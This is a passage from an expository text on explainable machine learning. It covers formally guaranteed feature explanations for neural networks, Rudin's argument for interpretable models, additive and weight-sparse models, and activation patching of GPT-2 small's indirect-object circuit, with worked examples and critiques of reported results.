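| Feature freed | Features still fixed | Counterexample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | low income, high debts, short history | none | drop |
| Low income | high debts, short history | no default, adequate income | keep |
| High debts | low income, short history | no default, low debts | keep |
| Short history | low income, high debts | none | drop |

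The result is {low income, high debts}. One pass is enough because freeing more features never removes a counterexample, so a feature that was necessary earlier in the pass is still necessary at the end.

The result depends on the order in which the features are tested. Working through the table from the bottom up would free the short history, the debts and the income without finding a counterexample, and leave {default}. Both answers are minimal, because removing any feature from either would break the guarantee, but {default} is the smallest.

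The order in which pixels are freed visibly changes the explanation of an image. Ignatiev and colleagues explained predictions on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels. When they freed pixels from the top left to the bottom right, the explanation consisted of the bottom part of the picture. They acknowledge that this is logically correct but may give users no reasonable hint about why the network chose that digit. They found the results better when they freed the pixels far from the centre first. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out that choosing a good order is circular, because it requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation should reveal.

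### What a guarantee costs

To search for counterexamples, a solver needs the model in the form of equations. Many neural networks use ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum and output it if it is positive and zero otherwise. Ignatiev and colleagues describe each neuron by

a·x + b = y − s, with y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0 and either y = 0 or s = 0

Here y is the neuron's output. If the weighted sum is −2, for example, the only solution is y = 0 and s = 2. Each neuron can be "on" or "off", so a network with 20 neurons has about a million possible patterns, and one with 1,000 neurons has about 10³⁰¹. Good solvers rule out most patterns without trying them, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially.

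Bassan and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Katz and co-workers that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample can be checked by running the network once, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The deletion algorithm repeats the search for every feature, so one MNIST image requires 784 searches.

Finding the smallest explanation is even harder. The problem is one level above NP because it involves searching for a set of features of a given size and, for each candidate set, searching the values of the other features to check that none change the prediction. Ignatiev and colleagues solve it with hitting sets, by collecting counterexamples and repeatedly guessing the smallest set of features that rules out all those found so far.

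In the loan example, the first guess is the empty set. The solver might return an approved applicant with no default and an adequate income, which shows that any explanation must include the default or the low income. Suppose the next guess is {low income}. The solver finds an approved applicant with a low income but no default and low debts, so the explanation must also include the default or the high debts. The smallest set that meets both conditions is {default}, and the solver finds no counterexample to it. This example took three searches, but the number can grow exponentially with the number of features.

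Ignatiev and colleagues tested both algorithms on 12 datasets with 9 to 32 features, using networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. The deletion algorithm explained every case in all 12 datasets, but the search for the smallest explanations finished within half an hour per dataset on only nine. On those nine, deletion kept 58% of the features on average and took about 0.17 seconds per explanation, while the smallest explanations contained 53% and took about 1.5 seconds. Removing another 5% of the features rarely seems worth waiting nine times as long.

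MNIST was much harder, even with a network of 15 or 20 hidden neurons that only had to distinguish two digits. A minimal explanation took 53 seconds on average and contained about 500 of the 784 pixels. The search for the smallest explanation never finished within an hour.

Marques-Silva argues that NP-hard problems may still be solvable in practice. He notes that solvers for propositional logic routinely decide formulas with millions of variables, and that formal explanations of random forests have taken less computation than heuristic ones. This is good evidence that worst-case theory can overstate how hard it is to explain tree-based models. The experiments so far support his argument much less for neural networks.

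### Models that are easy to explain exactly

Finding one explanation takes only polynomial time for some models, including decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and monotonic classifiers, according to Marques-Silva's 2022 survey.

For a decision tree, the software examines every leaf that gives a different prediction. If the path to each of those leaves conflicts with at least one fixed feature, no counterexample exists. Checking one set of fixed features takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

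A monotonic classifier never lowers its output when a feature rises. Two runs are therefore enough to check whether fixing a set of features guarantees the prediction, one with all the free features at their lowest values and one with all of them at their highest. If both runs give the original prediction, so does every input in between. In a linear model, each feature contributes separately to the total, so the worst case occurs when every free feature takes its worst value. Naive Bayes works the same way after taking logarithms. Networks that add up separate functions of each feature also allow shortcuts for this check.

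Explanations with a logical guarantee can be useful even for decision trees. Suppose the bank's tree tests income, then debts, then defaults, and an applicant has a low income, low debts and a recent default. The path to her refusal has three conditions, but the default alone guarantees the refusal. Marques-Silva reports that paths in decision trees can contain arbitrarily many unnecessary conditions.

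### Guarantees for a small neighbourhood

A guarantee over every possible input also covers inputs that never occur, such as images of random noise or a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. Features may end up in the explanation only to exclude these cases. One remedy is to tell the solver which inputs are possible. Most recent work on neural networks instead limits how far the free features may move. Bassan and colleagues require the prediction to stay the same only for inputs x̃ with

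‖x − x̃‖ ≤ ε

where ε is a small radius. In their experiments, each free pixel can change by at most ε. This makes the solver's task easier, because many neurons are always on or always off in such a small region.

It also makes the claim much weaker. Bassan and colleagues use ε = 0.01 for MNIST and ε = 0.001 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 1, 0.01 is about two and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. On the same scale, 0.001 is a quarter of one step, so the CIFAR-10 guarantee covers no other image that an ordinary file could store.

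A pixel outside such an explanation may therefore still matter a great deal. If the network gives the same answer throughout the neighbourhood, the empty set of pixels is a sufficient explanation. That explanation would show that the network is stable near the image, but not what it uses to recognise the object. A loan explanation with the same restriction might guarantee a refusal only for incomes within 100 a year of the applicant's, which would be of little use to her.

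### Starting from a smaller network

Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation each search needs by first using a simplified version of the network. They merge neurons that behave similarly in the neighbourhood, such as neurons whose output is always close to 1, and add a margin that covers the error from merging. The simplified network returns a range for each class instead of a single number, and the original network's output always lies within that range. If the lowest score for the predicted class is at least as high as the highest score for every other class, the prediction also holds for the original network.

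They illustrate this with a small network that has three inputs and gives class 1 a score of 15 and class 2 a score of 46. The ranges below show what happens when some inputs are free, with a merging rule that they simplify for the illustration:

| Fixed features | Network | Class 1 | Class 2 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | original | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | sufficient |
| 2 and 3 | all hidden neurons merged | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | sufficient |
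| 3 | all hidden neurons merged | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | undecided |
| 3 | two hidden neurons merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | sufficient |

The overlap between 17 and 28 in the third row may come from the margin of error, so it doesn't show that feature 3 is insufficient. The algorithm therefore takes a possible counterexample from the simplified network and runs it on the original. If the original's prediction changes, the feature has to stay in the explanation. Otherwise the algorithm splits some merged neurons and tries again. This technique is called abstraction refinement, and with enough time it gives the same explanation as deletion on the full network.

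In the experiments, the simplified network started with 10% of the neurons and grew in steps of 10%. The MNIST network had several fully connected layers of 200 neurons. The CIFAR-10 network had two convolutional and three fully connected layers. The network for GTSRB, a collection of traffic sign photographs, had two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The MNIST images had 784 pixels, and the others had 1,024. The table shows the average time for a complete explanation, and the number of pixels left in the explanation when a time limit stopped the process early.

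| Data | Seconds, full network | Seconds, abstraction refinement | Time limit (seconds) | Pixels left, full network | Pixels left, abstraction refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 | 122 | 100 | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 | 1,181 | 1,000 | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB | 23,504 | 10,235 | 10,000 | 502 | 231 |

Even with this saving, explaining one traffic sign took nearly three hours. Anchors took less than two seconds on all three datasets, but most of its explanations failed the formal test of sufficiency.

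The guarantee still holds if the algorithm stops early, because it frees a pixel only after proving that the rest are sufficient. The 231 pixels left for a traffic sign after 10,000 seconds therefore guarantee the prediction within the neighbourhood, though some of them may be unnecessary. This is typical of a sound approximation, which can make an explanation longer than necessary but not false.

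### Freeing many features at once

Freeing one pixel at a time is slow, but testing pixels separately and then freeing all those that pass is unsafe, because freeing two features together can change the decision even if freeing either one alone does not. In the loan example, the bank would still refuse the applicant if only her default disappeared or only her income rose, but it would approve her if both happened.

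FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, handles this by calculating a limit on the combined effect of a whole group. If the network predicts class c, then for each rival class i the method finds a bound of the form

f_i(x′) − f_c(x′) ≤ b_i + Σ_(j∈A) c_ij

Here A is the group of freed features, b_i is the value of the bound at the original input, and c_ij is the most that feature j can add in favour of class i. If the right-hand side is at most zero for every rival class, no rival can overtake class c, so it is safe to free the whole group.

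Choosing the largest group of features to free is a packing problem. Each rival class has a budget of −b_i, and each freed feature uses up part of every budget. In one of the paper's examples, two rivals have budgets of 10 and 20. Feature 1 uses 2 and 8, feature 2 uses 7 and 4, and feature 3 uses 3 and 3. FAME frees feature 3 first because its largest share of any budget, 30%, is the lowest of the three. Adding feature 1 brings the totals to 5 and 11, which are within both budgets. Adding feature 2 would raise the first total to 12, which exceeds the budget of 10, so feature 2 stays fixed.

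The bounds are loose when many features can vary, so FAME limits how many may vary at once. It frees a group of features, then recalculates tighter bounds for the next round. At the end, it tests the remaining features one by one.

The resulting explanation is sufficient but may not be minimal, so Boumazouza and colleagues measure how far from minimal it could be. They try to change the prediction by freeing each remaining pixel. If this attack succeeds, the pixel must stay. If it fails, the pixel is undecided, and a further exact search could remove at most all the undecided pixels. That search uses VeriX+, an earlier method that also frees pixels in groups but relies on an exact solver.

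The table compares the methods on a laptop. Each entry gives the average number of pixels in the explanation and the time in seconds.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME's bounds alone | FAME, then VeriX+ | Undecided pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 | 225 in 8.8 | 224 in 13.7 | 44 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 | 122 in 5.6 | 114 in 33.8 | 104 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 | 333 in 5.3 | 333 in 9.3 | 12 |
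| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 | 322 in 7.4 | 322 in 138.1 | 220 |

The paper describes the number of undecided pixels as the average distance from a minimal explanation, but the true distance was much smaller. On average, the exact search removed fewer than nine pixels from the explanations for the MNIST convolutional network and fewer than one from those for each of the other networks. FAME's bounds alone gave smaller explanations than VeriX+ in three of the four tests. The exception was the fully connected GTSRB network, although the paper states that FAME's explanations are consistently smaller. VeriX+ can produce larger explanations because it guarantees a minimal explanation, not the smallest one, just as {low income, high debts} is minimal although {default} is smaller.

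Boumazouza and colleagues describe these networks as medium- to large-scale, but the fully connected ones have only two hidden layers of ten neurons. A harder test used ResNet-2B, a network with five convolutional and two linear layers, on CIFAR-10. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. With changes of up to two brightness steps allowed, FAME's repeated rounds freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels in about 32 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor. A single round freed fewer than six. Boumazouza and colleagues also report an average of only 241 freed pixels for the full procedure. They don't explain why this average is lower even though the procedure's final tests can only free more pixels, so the two averages may cover different sets of images.

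### Guarantees against one chosen alternative

Ordinary abductive explanations have to exclude every alternative class, even though confusing a stop sign with a 60 km/h sign is more dangerous than confusing it with a "no passing" sign. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) introduces ViTaX, a method that lets the user choose which alternative to exclude. ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly a small change in each would affect the chosen class's score. It then finds the longest run of pixels from the top of the ranking that can all change by up to ε without the chosen class overtaking the original one.

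Adding pixels to the run can only widen the range of possible scores, so if the top 400 pixels fail the test, the top 500 will fail too. ViTaX can therefore use a binary search, which takes about ten solver queries for an MNIST image instead of 784. ViTaX took 12 seconds on average for MNIST and 47 seconds for GTSRB, compared with 700 and 1,536 seconds for VeriX, the predecessor of VeriX+.

An abductive explanation, such as VeriX's, lists the features that must stay fixed, while ViTaX lists features that may change. ViTaX guarantees that changing those pixels will not turn the stop sign into a 60 km/h sign. The sizes of the two sets therefore don't favour either method, although Wang and colleagues count ViTaX's smaller sets as an advantage (121 pixels on MNIST, against 472 for VeriX). With the same ranking of pixels, a smaller ViTaX set actually gives a weaker guarantee, because it allows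 fewer pixels to change.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the other classes. Wang and colleagues write that the original classification persists, but the test in their evaluation compares only the original class with the chosen one. A stop sign that passes this test could still be classified as a "no passing" sign.

ViTaX can use different solvers. In a test on a small MNIST model, the exact solver took 31 seconds and certified an average of 130 pixels as safe to change. A sound approximate solver took 2 seconds and certified 111. Because the approximation is sound, the pixels it certified were safe to change, though it missed some others that were also safe.

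For larger networks, including one with about 694,000 parameters, Wang and colleagues switched to a solver called CP-Star, which took about a minute per explanation. These results are probably not proofs. The paper's list of sound solvers doesn't include CP-Star, and the work it cites for CP-Star concerns probabilistic robustness. In the test on the small model, CP-Star certified an average of 130.28 pixels, compared with 129.66 for the exact solver. A sound solver can't certify more than the exact solver on the same images, because the exact result is already the longest safe run.

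### Probabilistic guarantees

Allowing some exceptions makes explanations shorter. A sufficient set keeps the prediction the same with probability 1, and a probabilistic explanation lowers that threshold, for example to the 0.95 that Anchors often uses. Suppose each of the four problems in the loan example is present in half of all applicants, independently of the others. The bank then refuses 75% of applicants with a low income. With a threshold of 0.7, "low income" alone would explain a refusal, even though the bank approves the other 25%. Such exceptions are the problem that motivated formal explanations, but here the reader at least knows how common they are.

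That probability depends on which applicants are likely. It can be difficult to compute because it requires knowing how many counterexamples there are, whereas proving ordinary sufficiency only requires showing that there are none.

The deletion algorithm is also no longer guaranteed to find a minimal set. Suppose another refused applicant has a recent default and high debts but an adequate income. With nothing fixed, the chance of a refusal is 62.5%. Fixing the adequate income lowers it to 50%, and fixing the default as well raises it to 100%. If the threshold is 60%, the empty set passes, {adequate income} fails, and {adequate income, default} passes. A search that stops when no single feature can be removed may therefore miss a smaller set that passes.

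If software computes the probability exactly, the explanation still correctly states how often the prediction holds. Anchors estimates the probability from samples, so the true figure may be below the threshold. If 1,000 random samples contain no exception, this shows with 95% confidence only that exceptions make up less than about 0.3% of the inputs the samples are drawn from. That may be acceptable for film reviews, but for an image it still allows an enormous number of counterexamples, and an attacker could search for one. More samples reduce the risk but don't remove it, whereas a sound method that runs out of time only leaves extra features in the explanation.

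Sampling can still help with a proof. A counterexample is valid however it is found, so FAME can use quick attacks to show that a pixel must stay in the explanation. If the attacks find no counterexample, only a sound check can show that none exists. Ignatiev and colleagues also suggest using their method to check explanations from heuristic methods and remove unnecessary features from them.

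## Models built so that they need no separate explanation

All of the methods so far try to explain a finished model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that for high-stakes decisions people should instead train a model they can read, which needs no separate explanation.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin uses "explanation" for a second model that reproduces most of what an opaque model does. If the second model matched the original everywhere, a bank could use it and discard the original. A second model that a bank keeps alongside the original must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the original for 90% of loan applicants, it misdescribes the decision for the other 10%, and an applicant can't tell which group she is in. Afroogh and colleagues later extended this argument to all post hoc explanations.

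A surrogate can also match the original model's output while relying on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and that race is correlated with age and criminal history. The linear model could therefore have depended on race even if COMPAS does not.

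Even a correct explanation may leave out too much to be useful. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog with heat maps of the regions a network used as evidence for two labels. The maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same.

Complicated models also make user errors more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, so if staff mistype 1% of all entries, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one error. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, an omission that a judge could see at once in a readable model.

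Rudin's alternative to COMPAS has three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. An algorithm found these rules in under a minute by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, a rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. On data from Broward County, Florida, the three rules have error rates similar to those of COMPAS.

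This comparison is weaker evidence against complex models than it seems. Rudin notes that COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, and that people could probably read it if it were public. The comparison still supports her proposal to ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. A milder version would only require organisations to report the accuracy of readable methods.

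### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, although many researchers assume they are. Her main theoretical reason is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect. The Rashomon set contains all the models whose performance is close to the best.

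*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares seven types of model on loan data from FICO, a US credit-scoring company. The models, which included an eight-layer neural network, predicted defaults with accuracies between 69.7% and 73.8%. The most accurate was a readable additive model. The models also relied on different features. Scrambling one feature, an external risk estimate, increased the loss of boosted trees by 18%, but that of the additive model by only 1%. A decision tree with seven leaves reached about 72% accuracy and took eight seconds to find.

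The formal argument assumes that every complex model has a simpler one within some distance δ of it, where distance measures how much two models differ as functions. Any ball of radius δ that fits inside the Rashomon set therefore contains a simple model, which is accurate because every model in the set is. If ten separate balls fit, the set contains at least ten simple, accurate models.

The set of models that perform about equally well is larger when noise makes outcomes partly random. Complex models then tend to fit chance patterns in the training data, so analysts do better with simpler types of model, and a larger share of those perform similarly.

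The case for these models depends mostly on the assumption that an accurate simple model always exists. Rudin and colleagues find this reasonable for trees, partly because a single deeper tree can reproduce any set of boosted trees, but that deeper tree may be too big to read. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that accurate simple models exist, but only under stated assumptions. To check for one in practice, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends training several very different kinds of model. If they perform about equally well, a simple model probably can too.

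### Accuracy on tabular data

Recent comparisons support Rudin on tabular data, at least for flexible readable models. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) adds up a separate curve for each feature, usually with terms for pairs of features. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares methods on 40 datasets, 16 of them synthetic, by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The EBM averaged 0.9188, slightly ahead of the opaque tree ensembles LightGBM (0.9174) and XGBoost (0.9168). The paper's own readable models are more compact and averaged 0.9105 and 0.9048. An EBM with dozens of curves is much harder to understand than a model made of three rules, so there is still some trade-off between accuracy and compactness.

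*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports an even closer result in one setting, where an EBM scored 0.8430 and four opaque models scored between 0.8430 and 0.8440. The EBM processed data on 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL, a large pretrained model for tables, took 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

The simplest models sometimes do much worse than XGBoost. On one dataset in *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression had a macro F1 score (a measure that gives every class equal weight) of 0.476, decision trees 0.844 and XGBoost 0.942. On another, decision trees scored 0.448 and XGBoost 0.638. XNNTab, a neural network designed to be readable, nearly matched XGBoost on the second dataset with 0.634, but scored only 0.878 on the first.

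Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, partly answers such results. She considers linear models too simple for many problems and distinguishes optimised trees from those of CART, a 1984 method that chooses splits by rules of thumb. Optimisation takes time, however. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and finds that those designed to produce sparse models take significantly longer to train. A bank needs this extra time only once per model, whereas it must compute a post hoc explanation for every applicant.

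### Exact attribution in an additive model

An additive model has the form

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + f_n(x_n)

where each f_i can be any curve. A model of reoffending, for example, can let the risk fall with age and then level off, which a linear model can't do.

An additive score can reproduce the loan decisions from the previous section. Every applicant starts with 3 points, and the bank refuses anyone whose total is below zero. The table shows an applicant with all three problems.

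| Feature | Points | Compared with an applicant without problems | Compared with the average applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | −3 | −3 | −1.5 |
| High debts | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| Recent default | −4 | −4 | −2 |

Her total is 3 − 3 − 2 − 4 = −6. The last two columns are Shapley values, which can be calculated without sampling. Low income lowers her total by 3 points whatever her other features are, so every order of adding the features gives the same result. In the film review, "good" added 0.6 or nothing depending on the order. The bank still has to choose what to compare her with. The last column assumes that half of all applicants have each problem.

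Interactions between features make the attribution ambiguous again. Suppose the bank takes off 2 more points from anyone with both low income and high debts. Compared with an applicant without problems, the Shapley values become −4, −3 and −4, because they split the extra 2 points equally between income and debts. The total is correct, but the model itself doesn't assign one point to each feature.

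### The smallest guaranteed explanation

An additive structure also makes it much easier to find the smallest set of features that guarantees a decision. Without the extra penalty, the refused applicant could gain at most 2 points if her debts changed, 3 if her income changed and 4 if her default disappeared. Letting her debts and income both vary could raise her score only to −1, so the bank would still refuse her. Letting the default vary as well could raise it to 3, enough for approval. The smallest explanation is therefore {default}. Freeing the features with the smallest effects first always frees as many as possible, so there is no need to try other orders.

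Neural additive models use a small neural network for each curve, so these maximum effects are not obvious. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* uses a solver to put upper and lower bounds on each effect within a small neighbourhood, tightening them until the effects can be ranked. A binary search then finds how many features can be left free, and the number of queries it makes to the whole model grows only logarithmically with the number of features. Including queries to the separate curves, the total grows at most linearly with the size of the model, whereas for general networks it can grow exponentially.

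On breast cancer data, the explanations averaged 4.0 features and took 36 seconds, compared with 16.6 features and 635 seconds for the deletion algorithm with a fixed order. On FICO's data they were also shorter, at 5.6 features instead of 15.6, but took 318 seconds instead of 146.

People usually read these models by plotting the curves, which is less reliable than using a solver because the plotted points can miss narrow peaks. When the researchers replaced the solver with 1,000 evenly spaced points on each curve, only 25% of the FICO explanations passed a formal check.

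*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) proves that interactions can remove the advantage completely. Even if no term involves more than some fixed number of features, finding the smallest explanation can be as hard as for a general network. This is because a feature that appears in two terms must have the same value in both. In the paper's example, setting a free feature to 0 makes the two terms −2 and 3, and setting it to 1 makes them 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so the decision does not change, but adding the worst case for each term gives −4.

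Refaeli and colleagues offer two ways to keep the number of query rounds linear. Software can add up the separate worst cases anyway, which is a sound approximation. Alternatively, developers can allow interactions only within small, separate groups of features, which lets the software treat each group as a unit and find the true minimum.

With such groups, explanations on FICO's data contained 21% of the features on average and took 12 minutes, compared with 55% and 50 minutes for deletion. Larger interactions improved accuracy on a bicycle-sharing dataset from 91.6% with pairs to 93.0% with sets of four, but made explanations substantially harder to compute.

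### Unnecessary conditions in decision trees

Decision trees are among the models Rudin recommends, but their paths can list unnecessary conditions, as in the loan example in the previous section. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) finds such a condition in one of the three paths of a textbook tree with only two tests.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, found explanation redundancy even in trees optimised to be sparse. They proved that only a very restricted class of functions has trees without it. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, concluded that "interpretable" models need explaining too. In one of their examples, a tree for tic-tac-toe positions, two of the five features are enough to guarantee the prediction.

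This is consistent with Rudin's claim that a readable model gives a faithful account, since the path correctly records what the tree did. But an applicant who reads the path might try to fix something that made no difference. The algorithms of Izza and colleagues remove the unnecessary conditions in negligible time. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev themselves consider fast exact explanations a good reason to use such models.

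### Images and language

Rudin's case is weaker for images and language, as her theory predicts. Two borrowers with identical records may differ in whether they repay, but a photograph settles whether it contains a chair. Without noise, there may be fewer equally good models to choose from, and Rudin accepts that extremely complex networks dominate both fields. Individual inputs also mean less, so a short list of pixels can't be a good explanation in the way a short list of financial facts can.

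For images, Rudin proposes networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as the head and throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. The network chooses a species by adding up the weighted similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. A user can read the sum, but a neural network still computes the similarities, so the user can see that two throats matched without knowing why.

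### Language models with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to build language models whose workings people could read. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

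They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part was frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss. Disabling only the circuit made performance much worse.

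The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, then copies the type to the end of the string.

Another circuit computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average, and the full model did close such nested lists incorrectly. This correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence for their account than a plausible description of the circuit would be. Very long lists also caused the error in ordinary models of similar ability.

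The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable capability, and Gao and colleagues consider them "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". At a fixed model size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and is more capable, but the researchers have struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Interpreting each of three circuits also took about a day of a researcher's work.

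*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one by one, which is not true of ordinary models. To apply the idea to ordinary models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal values. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back to the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect.

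## Exact accounts of small parts of a network

Most research in mechanistic interpretability examines networks that nobody designed to be readable. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) compares this research to working back from a compiled program to its source code. The comparison comes from Chris Olah, who led early work on circuits in image networks.

The field began with the idea that researchers should first describe a few parts of a network completely and correctly, and leave the rest for later. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) defend this approach by analogy with biology, where detailed study of one species often teaches people about others. They expect very detailed accounts of single tasks to reveal things that also occur in other models.

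These accounts are local to a small part of the network, whereas a LIME explanation is local to a small region of inputs and treats the whole model as one function. Researchers usually test a circuit on many inputs that call for the same behaviour.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests what an internal value contributes by replacing it with the value from a different input. *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a tutorial for the TransformerLens software library, applies it to GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The clean prompt begins "After John and Mary went to the store" and ends "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "John". The corrupted prompt has "John gave" instead of "Mary gave", so the correct answer is "Mary".

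The model gives every possible next word a raw score called a logit. The tutorial subtracts the logit of "Mary" from that of "John". The result is 4.276 on the clean prompt, which means the model considers "John" about 72 times as likely as "Mary". On the corrupted prompt it is −2.738, so "Mary" is about 15 times as likely. Patching then takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its internal values.
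2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, but overwrite the values at one layer and one word with the saved ones.
3. Let the later layers compute as usual and record the new logit difference.
4. Calculate how much of the clean result has returned: (patched difference + 2.738) / (4.276 + 2.738).

If the patched difference were 3.0, the patch would have restored 82% of the clean result. Testing every layer at each of the prompt's 17 tokens takes 204 runs. This becomes slow for larger models, and Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes an approximation that estimates every patch from three passes through the network.

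In the early layers, patching has an effect only at the second "Mary", the one word that differs between the prompts. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) then move the information to the final word.

Patching finds only the parts of the model that process the difference between the two prompts. This pair can't show how the model predicts that a name should come next, because a name should come next in both prompts. Results from a single pair can also depend on accidents of the chosen prompts. Nanda found that a fixed bias in GPT-2 small raises the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary". This effect cancels out if researchers average over pairs with the names swapped.

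*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of the patch matters too. Copying clean values into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted values into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. If a behaviour needs both component A and component B, restoring either one alone does nothing, but breaking either one stops the behaviour. If A or B is enough by itself, restoring either one brings the behaviour back, but breaking only one has no effect, so someone who only breaks components one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

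### The circuit for indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues used path patching, a refined form of patching, to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like these, a task they call indirect object identification. Path patching changes what one component passes to another while leaving the first component's other effects alone. They worked backwards from the output and found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

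The circuit roughly follows a three-step algorithm: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. At the second "Mary", some heads detect that the name has already occurred. Four "S-inhibition" heads pass this information to the final position, where they steer three "name mover" heads away from the repeated name. The name movers then copy the name they attend to, which is usually the right one. To check the copying, Wang and colleagues calculated what these heads would output if they attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

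Two heads unexpectedly make the right answer less likely, perhaps because this limits the penalty for confident mistakes. When the researchers switched off all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight "backup" heads took over the copying.

The researchers then tested the circuit in three ways. They switched off a head by replacing its output with its average output over similar sentences containing three unrelated names.

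| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Switch off every head outside the circuit | Logit difference of 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the full model (87%) |
| Completeness | Switch off the same heads in the circuit and in the full model, and compare | Similar results for random sets and whole classes, but gaps of up to 3.09 for sets chosen to maximise the gap |
| Minimality | Check whether each head contributes | Every head accounts for at least 1% of the original logit difference |

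The 87% does not show that the circuit is complete, because a simpler circuit without the backup heads and the two opposing heads came within 0.1 of the full model, even though it leaves out parts that the model uses. The completeness test is harder to pass. It produced a gap of 3.09, which is nearly as large as the effect the circuit is supposed to explain. The sets of heads that produced such gaps usually spanned several classes and had no obvious meaning.

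Wang and colleagues also left some components unexplained. For example, they didn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. They studied only attention heads, not the MLP layers (the layers of neurons between the attention layers), but the model can't perform the task if all the MLP layers after the first are switched off.

TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* later found the same broad stages as the original paper, using quick, generic methods on eight prompts. It also notes that a later version of the paper replaced one of the backup heads. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work on another model in which backup components made up for about 70% of a lost effect. A head that produces most of an effect can therefore seem less than a third as important as it is.

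The three-step algorithm has held up less well than the list of heads. If an extra sentence repeated the other name too, the algorithm would discard both. Wang and colleagues found that adding such a sentence makes the model prefer the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. The increase supports their account, but the algorithm doesn't explain why the model still prefers the right name the other 77% of the time. Later experiments with such prompts suggest that the model reuses the same heads and adds some connections between them.

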